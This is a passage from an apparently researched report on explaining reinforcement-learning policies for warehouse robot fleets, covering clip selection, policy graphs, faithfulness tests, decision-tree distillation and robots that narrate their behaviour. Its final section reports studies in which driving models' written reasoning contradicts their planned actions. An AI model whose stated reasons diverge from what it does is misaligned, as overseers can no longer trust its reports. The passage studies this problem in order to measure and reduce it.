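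This design compares two tools that a warehouse might realistically choose between, but it doesn't measure what a causal model adds, because the group that receives one loses access to the earlier states. A replay of the last two minutes would show the coordinator the carton falling and the traffic changing direction, and the warehouse could offer the replay without explaining the policy.

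## Explaining the behaviour of a policy or a whole fleet

A correct explanation of one decision may not apply to the next. In the junction example, the robot would have driven on if the technician had been more than about 7.1 metres away. That explanation covered only one robot and the tote it was carrying. If the delivery value of driving on rose from 6.0 to 7.5, as it might for an urgent tote, the robot would drive on at any distance over 3.75 metres. An operator who had seen only the first explanation might wrongly conclude that robots always wait for people within 7 metres.

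Operators need a broader explanation of the policy when they set a rule for blocked aisles or decide whether odd behaviour is normal. Researchers have tried showing people selected episodes, drawing the policy as a graph, answering questions about it and teaching it through exercises.

### Selected episodes

The simplest summary is a short video of the policy at work. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects the clips automatically. As Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, explain, it looks for states where the agent's decision makes a large difference to how well it does. The usual measure is the gap between the best and worst action values:

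$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The software runs the policy, computes $I(s)$ for every state along the way and keeps the clips with the highest values. At the junction, the gap is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. If the technician were 1 metre away, driving on would score −7.0 and the gap would be 10.3. In an empty aisle, the gap might be 0.2. The video would therefore mostly show robots stopping close to people.

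Selecting moments with large gaps in action value could suit a safety review, but coordinators would learn little about the ordinary waits that puzzle them, because those have small gaps. The selection also depends on the action values being sensible. In the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues studied, the agent predicted heavy penalties for attacks it no longer made, and such penalties would put harmless moments at the top of the list.

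The method also requires few enough actions that the value of the worst one can be worked out. The MIT and Symbotic network chooses among too many priority orders for that.

### Policy graphs

An abstract policy graph covers more of the policy by grouping similar states. Each node is a group, such as "carrying a tote, next aisle blocked", and each arrow shows how often the policy leads from one group to another. Shefin and colleagues build on a method of this kind called CAPS. Users supply yes-or-no statements in ordinary language. The software clusters up to 500 recorded time steps, then picks a grouping that predicts the transitions well and is still readable.

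*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) draws such graphs for teams. In its example, a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. Six yes-or-no statements per robot record whether it has found or completed each task, which allows 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, combinations for the three robots. The trained policy reached only 63 of these, with 577 transitions between them.

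Even 63 states are too many to take in, so the software extracts the most probable path from start to finish. It replaces each transition probability $p$ with a length of $-\log p$. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding lengths, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable path. The resulting chart has three columns, which show the drone and a ground vehicle rescuing the victim, the two ground vehicles removing the obstacle, and the drone putting out the fire.

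The most probable path can still be rare. This path has seven transitions between its eight states, so if each transition had a probability of 70%, the whole path would occur in only 8% of runs. A coordinator who saw the chart without the path's overall probability might mistake the path for the team's normal routine.

### Questions about a team

People can also question the graph. Boggess and colleagues adapted a method for single robots to answer three kinds of question:

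- **"When do these robots do this?"** The software separates the states where the robots take the action from those where they don't. It then looks for the shortest condition that distinguishes the two groups.
- **"Why don't they do it here?"** The software compares the present situation with the states where the robots do take the action, and reports what is missing.
- **"What do they do when this is true?"** The software lists the most frequent relevant actions in the matching states.

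Finding the shortest condition is a standard problem called Boolean minimisation, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of facts. The software therefore first discards facts that are irrelevant to the question. For a question about rescuing the victim, it keeps two of the six facts about each robot, which reduces the total from 18 to 6 and the worst-case computation by a factor of about 330,000. People have to specify beforehand which facts are relevant, so no answer will mention a fallen carton unless someone has listed fallen cartons as relevant.

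### Robots that act separately

This method assumes that the whole team follows one joint policy. In a decentralised team, each robot has its own policy, sees only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others. The separate logs may not reveal which of two robots finished first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, deal with this as follows:

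1. The software extracts from each robot's log the order in which it completed its tasks.
2. It draws one node per task and notes which robots completed it. An arrow leads from each task to the next one in the same robot's log.
3. It deletes every arrow that a longer chain of arrows makes redundant. The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks have a known order and others do not.
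4. For a "when" question, it draws diagrams for many runs. If no chain of arrows connects a task to the one in the question, it records that task as uncertain.
5. Boolean minimisation finds the shortest condition. Sentence templates then put it into words, with "must" for certain facts and "may" for uncertain ones.

Suppose three warehouse robots leave these logs:

| Robot | First run | Second run |
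|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charges, clears the aisle, carries the long load | Clears the aisle, carries the long load, charges |
| 2 | Fetches a frame, carries the long load | Fetches a frame, carries the long load |
| 3 | Refills a shelf | Refills a shelf |

Robots 1 and 2 carry the load together, so carrying the load is a single node labelled with both robots. Arrows lead to it from the nodes for clearing the aisle and fetching the frame. No arrow connects it to the shelf task, because robot 3 does that task alone.

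A coordinator asks when robots 1 and 2 carry the load. Let $a$ mean that the aisle is clear, $f$ that the frame is there, $s$ that the shelf is full and $k$ that robot 1 has charged. The software treats uncertain facts as true, so $s$ is true in both runs. If combinations missing from the logs count as cases where the load stays put, the condition is

$$(a\land f\land s\land k)\lor(a\land f\land s\land\lnot k)=a\land f\land s$$

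where $\land$ is "and", $\lor$ is "or" and $\lnot$ is "not". Charging drops out because the robots carried the load both with and without it. The answer could be "Robot 1 must clear the aisle and robot 2 must fetch the frame. Robot 3 may need to refill the shelf."

If the coordinator asks why the robots don't carry the load when only the aisle is clear, the answer is that the frame is missing, and perhaps the full shelf too. If the coordinator asks what happens after robot 1 clears the aisle, the answer lists carrying the load as certain, but fetching the frame and refilling the shelf only as possible, because it isn't known whether they come before or after the aisle is cleared. Someone who read only that answer could think the frame was optional.

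The word "must" is also stronger than the logs can support. It means that robot 1 cleared the aisle first in every recorded run, but the policy might favour that order and still be able to take the load another way. "May" can mean either that there is a real dependence or that information about the order is missing. Synchronised clocks would help supply the missing information. One run in which robot 3 refilled the shelf after the others had moved the load would prove that the shelf did not need to be full first.

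### Tests with up to nine robots

Boggess and colleagues tested the later method on four simulated grid worlds. Robots put out fires and rescue victims in the first, collect food in the second, pick up and deliver items in a warehouse in the third, and open doors for one another in the fourth. The table shows the size of the answers to "when" questions in the largest version of each, based on 100 runs.

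| Domain | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 |
| Doors | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The maximum of 9 robots and the maximum of 19 tasks come from different domains, and the warehouse domain had only 4 robots. It also produced the least useful answer, which listed 153 things that may matter and none that must. The reason is visible in its diagrams, which have 20 nodes, including the start, and 19 arrows. Every task therefore has exactly one predecessor, and each diagram is four separate task lists side by side.

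A diagram of completed tasks leaves out competition for space, which is how robots that mostly work alone affect each other. At the junction, robot 41 waits because robot 12 needs the cell, although they share no task. The method is better suited to teams that have to lift or open things together than to a fleet carrying totes.

The diagram for one search-and-rescue run has 8 nodes. A baseline that draws a separate policy graph for each robot takes 534, but it covers all 100 runs. Each run produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues point out that the 100 diagrams fall into only six types by number of arrows, though two diagrams with the same number of arrows can show quite different orders.

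They also ran two user studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 participants saw a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans. Participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 for the baseline (*p* ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries higher only for completeness, with no significant difference in trust or understanding.

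The second study tested the answers to questions with 21 participants, using a search-and-rescue map with four robots and four tasks. Participants did significantly better with the new method on all three kinds of question and took no longer to answer. They also rated the method higher on all seven scales, including trust. The gains are large, but the comparison favours the new method. One sample question offers "maybe" as an answer, which is hard to choose when the baseline's explanations never mention uncertainty.

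Working fleets are much larger. Symbotic's storage levels each hold well over 100 robots. In the Symbotic-style simulation with 120 robots and learned orders, the fleet completed about 1,360 tasks in 800 time steps. Going from 19 tasks to 1,360 multiplies the worst-case computation needed to draw a diagram by about 26 million. The actual computation may be far less, and the software can restrict a diagram to a few robots, such as those around a blocked aisle, but this may leave out the robot that started the jam.

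### Graphs with risk estimates

A coordinator looking at a policy graph can't tell whether a common route is also a risky one. Shefin and colleagues add this information in their method, xSRL. They train two extra networks to estimate what will follow each action. One estimates future reward. The other estimates future safety violations:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}c_{t'}\right]$$

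Here $c_{t'}$ is the cost of a violation at step $t'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each node shows both estimates averaged over its states. If a separate safety policy can take over from the main one, each arrow is also labelled with the policy that usually made the choice.

Averaging can hide the states that matter most. A node containing 99 states with a risk of 0.01 and one with a risk of 0.9 has an average risk of about 0.02. The risk estimates were also rough. Shefin and colleagues state in their introduction that the error in estimated risk was below 33.5%, but the errors in their results range from 33.2% to 62.8% depending on the agent. The graph predicted the agent's next action 63% of the time in normal operation and 43% when an attacker was interfering.

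In the user studies, 270 people watched videos of a simulated agent steering around obstacles. They then answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Each person received either the two estimates alone, the plain graph, or xSRL's combination of them.

| Correct answers | Estimates alone | Plain graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under attack, no protection | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
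| Agents under attack, with protection | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

The graph helped, but adding risk estimates to it, as xSRL does, made no difference for the unprotected agents, where a warning would be most valuable. For the protected agents, the table gives 73.7% for the plain graph, but the breakdown averages 64.5%. One of the figures must be wrong, so the gain from adding the estimates may be larger than the table suggests. When participants picked the safer of two agents, 84% were right with the plain graph, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the estimates alone.

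xSRL is more clearly useful to developers, who can look up the riskiest nodes, force bad actions there and see what goes wrong. In one test, forcing bad actions at half of the risky states reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. The team then added a shield, which made the agent much safer without retraining. All of this work used one simulated agent, so nobody has shown that the graphs would be readable for a fleet.

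### What the MIT and Symbotic network learned

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know what their network had learned about traffic. They paused a simulation of 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map at planning rounds 0, 30 and 100 of 160. At each pause, they drew 100 priority orders from the network and coloured each robot by its average rank. At rounds 30 and 100, robots inside congested areas tended to rank high. With random orders, every average was near the middle, and a serious jam had formed by round 100.

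They then let random orders build up a jam until round 30, when they switched to the network, which they had not trained specifically to clear jams it hadn't caused. Task completion began to recover around round 45, and much of the jam had cleared by round 100.

To find out how the jam cleared, Zheng and colleagues drew two arrows for each robot at round 45, one along its shortest path and one showing its actual next move. Several low-priority robots at the edge of the jam were moving away from their goals, which opened a narrow aisle for robots stuck deeper inside. Once those had passed, the robots at the edge could move forward again.

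A robot reversing away from its station looks faulty, but coordinators who know this pattern would be less likely to intervene. No operators took part in the analysis, so it is unknown whether they would recognise the pattern on a live screen.

The switch is stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because Zheng and colleagues changed the source of the orders and saw the traffic improve. It doesn't prove that ranking congested robots first caused the improvement. To show that, they would have to write the pattern as a rule and test it without the network. They did test a different rule, which ranks robots with the longest remaining path first. With 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, that rule completed 9.9 tasks per robot, compared with 11.3 for the network, though the network had five attempts per round and the rule only one. If a congestion rule performed almost as well as the network, a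 warehouse could use the rule instead and avoid much of the need for explanation.

### Comparing and checking plans

An operator who disagrees with a plan may want to know what would be wrong with an alternative. *CE-MRS* describes software that answers questions such as "Why isn't the dump truck clearing this debris?" The software builds the user's alternative, recalculates the schedule and routes, and reports whether the alternative is possible and how it differs from the original plan. It leaves out small timing differences to keep the answer short.

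In one example, the alternative takes 63 minutes instead of 46. The explanation gives the speed of each vehicle, 4 metres per second for the truck and 40 for the ambulance. The ambulance's true speed is 8, so the user can see that the planner used the wrong speed.

The study had 22 participants, who checked plans for four robots and seven tasks in six emergency scenarios. Four of the scenarios contained five data errors each. People with the new explanations corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for people with an earlier method. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, an average of 1.3 compared with 5.2. Part of the difference arose because the earlier method gave no explanation when the user's alternative was impossible. For errors in speed, which both methods could reveal, the difference was not significant.

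Finding more errors didn't help people judge whether their final plan was correct. Only 18.2% of their judgements were right with the new explanations, and 22.7% with the old ones. A warehouse that asked operators to approve plans using these explanations would still need an independent check.

The software explained a planner rather than a learned policy, but the same approach could work for the MIT and Symbotic system. Someone could ask what would happen if robot 41 ranked above robot 12, and the planner could test that order. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map, planning 20 steps ahead with a single order took about 0.22 seconds. Showing the effect on later jams would require a longer simulation.

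Kottinger and colleagues cut a plan into pictures so that a supervisor can check it for collisions. Their method builds on *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020). Cutting up an existing plan is easy. The software follows all the paths until one robot would enter a cell that another has already used in the current picture, then starts a new picture. In one example, a 23-step plan for three robots needs three pictures.

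Plans that can be explained with fewer pictures can take longer to carry out. In tests with up to eight robots, choosing such a plan usually added only a few steps, but one plan for three robots grew from 46 steps to 76 to remove a single picture. The increase is greatest when robots share a route. If ten robots follow one another through a corridor 20 cells long, the plan takes roughly 30 steps and about as many pictures to explain. If each robot waits until the one ahead has left, ten pictures are enough, but the plan takes about 200 steps.

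Warehouse aisles are corridors of this kind, and a fleet that replans every five seconds leaves no time to inspect pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian did not have anyone check plans by eye, so the benefit to supervisors is also untested. The method might help an engineer review a new layout, but it shows only that robots won't collide and doesn't explain why they are stuck.

### Teaching a policy through its mistakes

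Operators could learn the policy before a shift instead of receiving explanations during it. Existing methods show people a robot's best routes, test them on new maps and correct their answers. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) adds deliberately wrong routes, which learners have to correct while explaining their reasoning. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer tend to do better in later tests.

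The lessons work because each route reveals something about the reward. If a robot chose one route over another, the reward weights $\mathbf{w}$ must satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mu_{\text{chosen}}-\mu_{\text{other}})\ge 0$$

where each $\mu$ counts what the robot meets along a route, such as steps and busy stations. Suppose every step costs 1 point and passing a busy picking station costs $p$. A robot takes 16 steps to avoid the station when it could have passed it in 10, so $p$ is at least 6. On another map, it passes the station in 10 steps when the way round takes 20, so $p$ is at most 10. A trainee who has seen both routes can predict many others. For an erroneous example, the trainer could show the robot taking a 12-step detour around the station and ask the trainee to correct it.

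Narayan taught participants two simple policies in small grid worlds. In one, a taxi delivers a package while avoiding mud. In the other, a robot can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The findings suggest that seeing wrong routes and putting the reasoning into words helped people remember the policy over time. Participants who inferred the robot's rewards from its choices predicted its behaviour best.

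A coordinator could do such exercises before starting work, when nobody is waiting for a decision. With a single taxi, the trainee can see everything that affects the route, but in a fleet the same robot may take the long way round because of traffic three aisles away. A trainee who couldn't see that traffic would draw the wrong conclusion about the station. The lesson would also need updating after the policy is retrained, because a new version with $p=4$ would pass the station in cases where the coordinator had learned to expect a detour.

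## Whether an explanation is true to the policy

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what determines the policy's actions. An explanation can fit every route a trainee has seen and still be wrong, for example if hidden traffic caused the detours around the picking station.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Completeness and simplicity are different again. Suppose the robot at the junction is waiting because the MIT and Symbotic network ranked it below robot 12:

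| Explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Complete | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A more urgent tote has to pass first" | No, the network has no information about deadlines | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Robot 12 comes earlier in the order" | Yes | Yes | No, it leaves out why | Yes |
| A printout of every path, weight and calculation | Yes | Few people could judge | Yes | No |

Most coordinators would probably accept the explanation about urgency, which is the only false one.

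Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people can only judge plausibility. They also argue against measuring it by how well users perform with the explanations. They imagine a program that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

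Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. A method might be faithful enough in ordinary traffic but not at blocked aisles, and its users would need to know that.

### Changing what the explanation names

If a robot is waiting because of the technician, it should act differently when he isn't there. Developers can check this in a simulator by rerunning the same moment with the technician somewhere else. They can also keep the technician and remove everything else that might matter. Developers need both tests, because moving the technician has no effect if a second person would also have stopped the robot.

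A useful test of an explanation must be able to prove it wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for any check. It cites 2018 work on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, which means the output can't describe what the model learned.

In small simulated worlds, software can find exact explanations for a policy's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest change to a state that alters the action, and the connected region of states around the original state where the action stays the same. It queries the policy itself, so it avoids the errors a simplified copy could introduce. The search becomes difficult when there are many states to try. With 120 robots, moving exactly three of them by one cell each gives about 18 million variations, before excluding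 moves blocked by walls or other robots.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

People often use saliency maps to support broad claims about what a policy has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about RL agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

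Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the state of two Atari games: Breakout, in which the player hits bricks with a ball, and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man.

| Explanation | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Moved the bricks sideways, with the tunnel | The tunnel's saliency depended on its position |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomised, froze or reversed the score | The agent earned less, but the score's saliency hardly changed |
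| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Their saliency hardly changed |

The score affected how the Amidar agent played, so the maps correctly highlighted it. But they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so nobody could have used them to work out what effect the score had.

The test with enemies shows that observation isn't enough, because it can give statistical support to an explanation that fails an experiment. In ordinary play, one of the five enemies tended to be more salient when it was closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between saliency and distance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028.

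Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but not establish them. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, and mostly measured changes in saliency rather than in the agent's choice of action. The agent may therefore have reacted to nearby enemies in ways the maps didn't show.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared saliency methods. It used the test with randomised weights and also measured whether the pixels that a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. More recent experiments intervene on models that explain themselves in words, and their results are also discouraging.

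### Why average agreement misleads

Another common test applies when the explanation is a simple copy of the policy, such as a decision tree. Researchers run both on the same states and count how often they choose the same action:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{copy}}(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both use this score, which they call fidelity.

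A copy with 98% fidelity differs from the policy on 200 of 10,000 decisions. If 100 of the 10,000 are relevant to safety, the copy could be wrong about all of them:

| Decisions | Number | Copy agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to safety | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 9,900 | 9,800 | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

Scoring each kind of decision separately would reveal the problem. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) scores written explanations by recall as well as accuracy. Recall for stopping would be the share of the policy's stops that the explanation correctly predicts. If the 100 safety-relevant decisions were the policy's only stops, recall would be zero. Even if an explanation correctly predicted 100 out of 100 stops, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%, by the same calculation as for failure-free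 testing.

Counting every disagreement equally also ignores how much each one affects the robot's performance. Suppose a robot has to drive straight for 99 cells and then turn into a station. A copy that always drives straight agrees with the policy on 99 moves out of 100 but never delivers anything. A copy that takes a different route might disagree on almost every move and arrive only slightly later. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove that this can happen in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, with an example in which the policy with the better agreement score gets no reward and the one with the worse score gets almost the full reward.

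Even a copy that always agrees with the policy may reach its decisions differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS used only the other two. A causal model would be wrong in the same way if it predicted a robot's waits from the traffic when the policy was reacting to people.

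### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes work and use models they can read. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it were right everywhere, it could replace the black box.
2. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, people can't trust it in any particular case.
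3. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can highlight nearly the same parts of one photograph of a dog.
4. A black box with an explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.
5. An interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation, and can usually perform as well.
6. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should therefore deploy a black box if an equally good interpretable model exists.

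The first step is convincing for copies of a whole policy but not for narrower explanations. "Robot 12 comes earlier in the order" can be entirely true even though it couldn't replace the planner. Elashkin and Grumberg's smallest changes are also exact answers to a limited question. The second step assumes that nobody knows where the explanation fails, and careful testing could partly fix that.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about performance in step 5. Rudin's evidence includes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by choosing between algorithms.

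Both cases involve single predictions from tables of meaningful facts, but a fleet controller makes long sequences of decisions, and each affects what other robots can do next. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists interpretable reinforcement learning as one of ten open technical challenges, so the claim needs separate evidence for reinforcement learning.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs checking. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, which weight different parts of a network's input, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. The claim is safer for a decision tree that controls the robot, because the path through the tree is the actual computation. If a network controls the robot and the tree only serves to explain it, Rudin's objections apply to the tree as well.

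The conclusion also applies only to high-stakes decisions. If a separate circuit stops the robots for people, the decisions of a network that sets priorities may not be high-stakes, and a warehouse then has less reason, on this argument, to replace the network.

### Training a tree from a network

A decision tree is hard to train directly by RL, so Bastani and colleagues first train a network and then use it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

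1. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it reaches, with its action in each.
2. Draw a training set from these records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984.
4. Run the tree in the simulator. Label the states it reaches with the actions that the network would have taken, add them to the records and return to step 2.
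5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in further tests.

Step 4 matters because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in situations the network never encountered, where it has no examples to follow.

The weight of a state $s$ in step 2 is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the network acts as usual and the last term is the action value of the worst action. If the network always takes the action with the highest value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select video clips. The training set would therefore include a robot 1 metre from the technician about 50 times as often as one in an empty aisle, if both were equally common in the records. This helps with the problem of the 100 safety-relevant decisions, provided that the network's action values reflect the danger.

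The table gives the results. Cart-pole means balancing a pole on a moving cart, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees matched the network on the three easier tasks and scored 4% lower on half-cheetah. In Atari Pong, the tree received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network worked from images. An older method that gave every state equal weight needed 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly.

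Software can also verify trees much faster than networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a Pong state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took 12 to 649 seconds on four states, and the software did not finish the fifth within an hour.

In simplified Pong, verification of a decision tree copied from a network found a fault that 50 test games had missed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so the fault came from the copying, although the network may have had other faults that nobody could find. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and then proved that the corrected tree never loses. A warehouse that replaced a network with a tree would also need to test the tree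 separately.

### Direct training and programs

CART adds one question at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin complains that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would do, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) trains the tree directly instead of copying a network, and reports results competitive with imitation. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of tree as an optimisation problem, and reports solving it ten times faster than earlier approaches.

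Some researchers represent the policy as a short program instead. They define a small language of conditions and actions, and software searches it for a program that performs well. People can then change a line without retraining the policy, which is the aim of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Someone has to design suitable building blocks for the search. Bastani and colleagues note that an early method of this kind did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole.

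The longest-path-first rule that Zheng and colleagues tested is effectively a one-line program. It did worse than their network, but a longer program might close some of the gap.

### A tree that balances a pendulum

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a project from a master's seminar, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a network that balances a pole by applying a continuously variable force. (Training a simpler model to imitate a larger one is called distillation.) The tree applies at most seven tests before selecting a force.

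An ordinary tree looks at one measurement at a time, but whether a leaning pole is about to fall depends on both its angle $\theta$ and its rate of turning $\dot\theta$. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore gave the tree a combined measurement:

$$P=\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta$$

where $K_d$ sets how much the rate counts. This lets one question do the work of many. They also added random noise to the network's actions while recording it, so that the tree could learn how to recover from near-failures.

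Like the network, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. But it could choose only from a fixed set of forces, so it switched rapidly between pushing left and right. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear in a real machine. A warehouse robot with a similar tree might jerk between speeds, which the workers in Amazon's studies would dislike.

In the stability results, the pole reportedly swings to about 0.5 radians on either side, but a run counts as a failure beyond 0.209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Al-Tamari and Kadour also describe the swings as mathematical proof of stability, but 50 successful simulations are not a proof.

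### Can anyone read a large tree?

A tree with 9,757 nodes is hardly easier to understand than a network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* raises this objection to VIPER. VIPER's trees are explainable because software can always list the conditions behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. *RGMDT* (2024) treats trees with a depth below 6 as generally interpretable, and even the pendulum tree is slightly too deep by that standard.

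This objection applies to understanding the whole policy. A person only has to follow one path to explain one decision, and Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to 16 questions per path. Rudin likewise notes that a logical model can be large overall and still give short explanations. A large tree can also be easier for software to verify than a network, so an assessor might prefer a tree of 769 nodes even if it were useless to a coordinator.

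A small tree can also be easy to follow without being informative. One four-leaf tree in *RGMDT* tests whether an agent's Y coordinate is greater than 0.4652. Anyone can apply that rule, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is there or whether it should change when the shelves are moved. In the SILVER study, 30 people inferred a tree's actions in Ms. Pac-Man. All of them had RL training, so the study doesn't show whether warehouse staff could do the same.

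### Trees for many robots

If every robot has its own tree, each tree has to work alongside the others and cope with their mistakes. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents by training their trees together. According to *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), this method produces well-coordinated trees but is slow, while training each tree alone is fast but gives worse results.

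Their compromise, HYDRAVIPER, trains the trees separately on shared examples. It weights each state by the difference between the team's best and worst joint actions, so training focuses on moments when coordination matters. Chen and colleagues report that it matches the best earlier methods in much less time. Their tests included traffic signals on a seven-junction route in the German city of Ingolstadt, with one tree per junction.

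Finding the worst joint action requires comparing every joint action. If each robot can wait or move in any of four directions, four robots have 625 joint actions and ten have nearly 10 million. HYDRAVIPER can divide a large group into smaller teams whose members influence one another, but in a warehouse a jam may spread from one team to the next. *RGMDT* also warns that separate trees may not accurately reflect decisions the agents make jointly.

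Replacing the MIT and Symbotic network with a tree would be harder still, because a tree can't have a separate leaf for every possible order of 120 robots. The tree could instead score each robot, perhaps by how crowded its surroundings are, and the planner could sort the robots by score. This would be readable but would lose some of what the network learns by comparing the robots' paths.

### Robots that narrate their behaviour

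Locus Robotics makes robots that work alongside human pickers. In a company blog post, *Real AI for Real Warehouses*, Hart (2025) reports that its head of AI, Oscar Mendez, is working towards robots that comment on their own behaviour in plain language. One imagined example is "I'm rerouting due to congestion near Aisle 7." The post presents this as a goal and doesn't describe how the software would produce such sentences or how anyone would check them.

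Software could fill in a template from the planner's records, making the explanation about as accurate as the records. A language model could instead write a plausible reason from a description of the scene. In some newer systems, the same model writes its reasoning and then chooses the action.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied this last kind in self-driving cars. They compared one model before and after RL training on 200 scenes. The model's planned path often improved even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

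They then trained a second model to check whether each step was consistent with the others, for example whether the planned path carried out the stated manoeuvre. On German roads, 61.4% of outputs passed all the checks when RL rewarded both consistency and accurate paths, compared with 43.4% when it rewarded only accurate paths. Adding the consistency reward also raised the error in the path by about 4%. However, Google's Gemini model both labelled the checker's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts.

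Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, a model generated an explanation that it should slow down for a cyclist but a plan to speed up. The best model produced a matching explanation and response in only 7.6% of scenes (five), compared with 4.6% (three) for an existing driving model. The claimed improvement of 1.6 times is therefore based on a difference of only two scenes.

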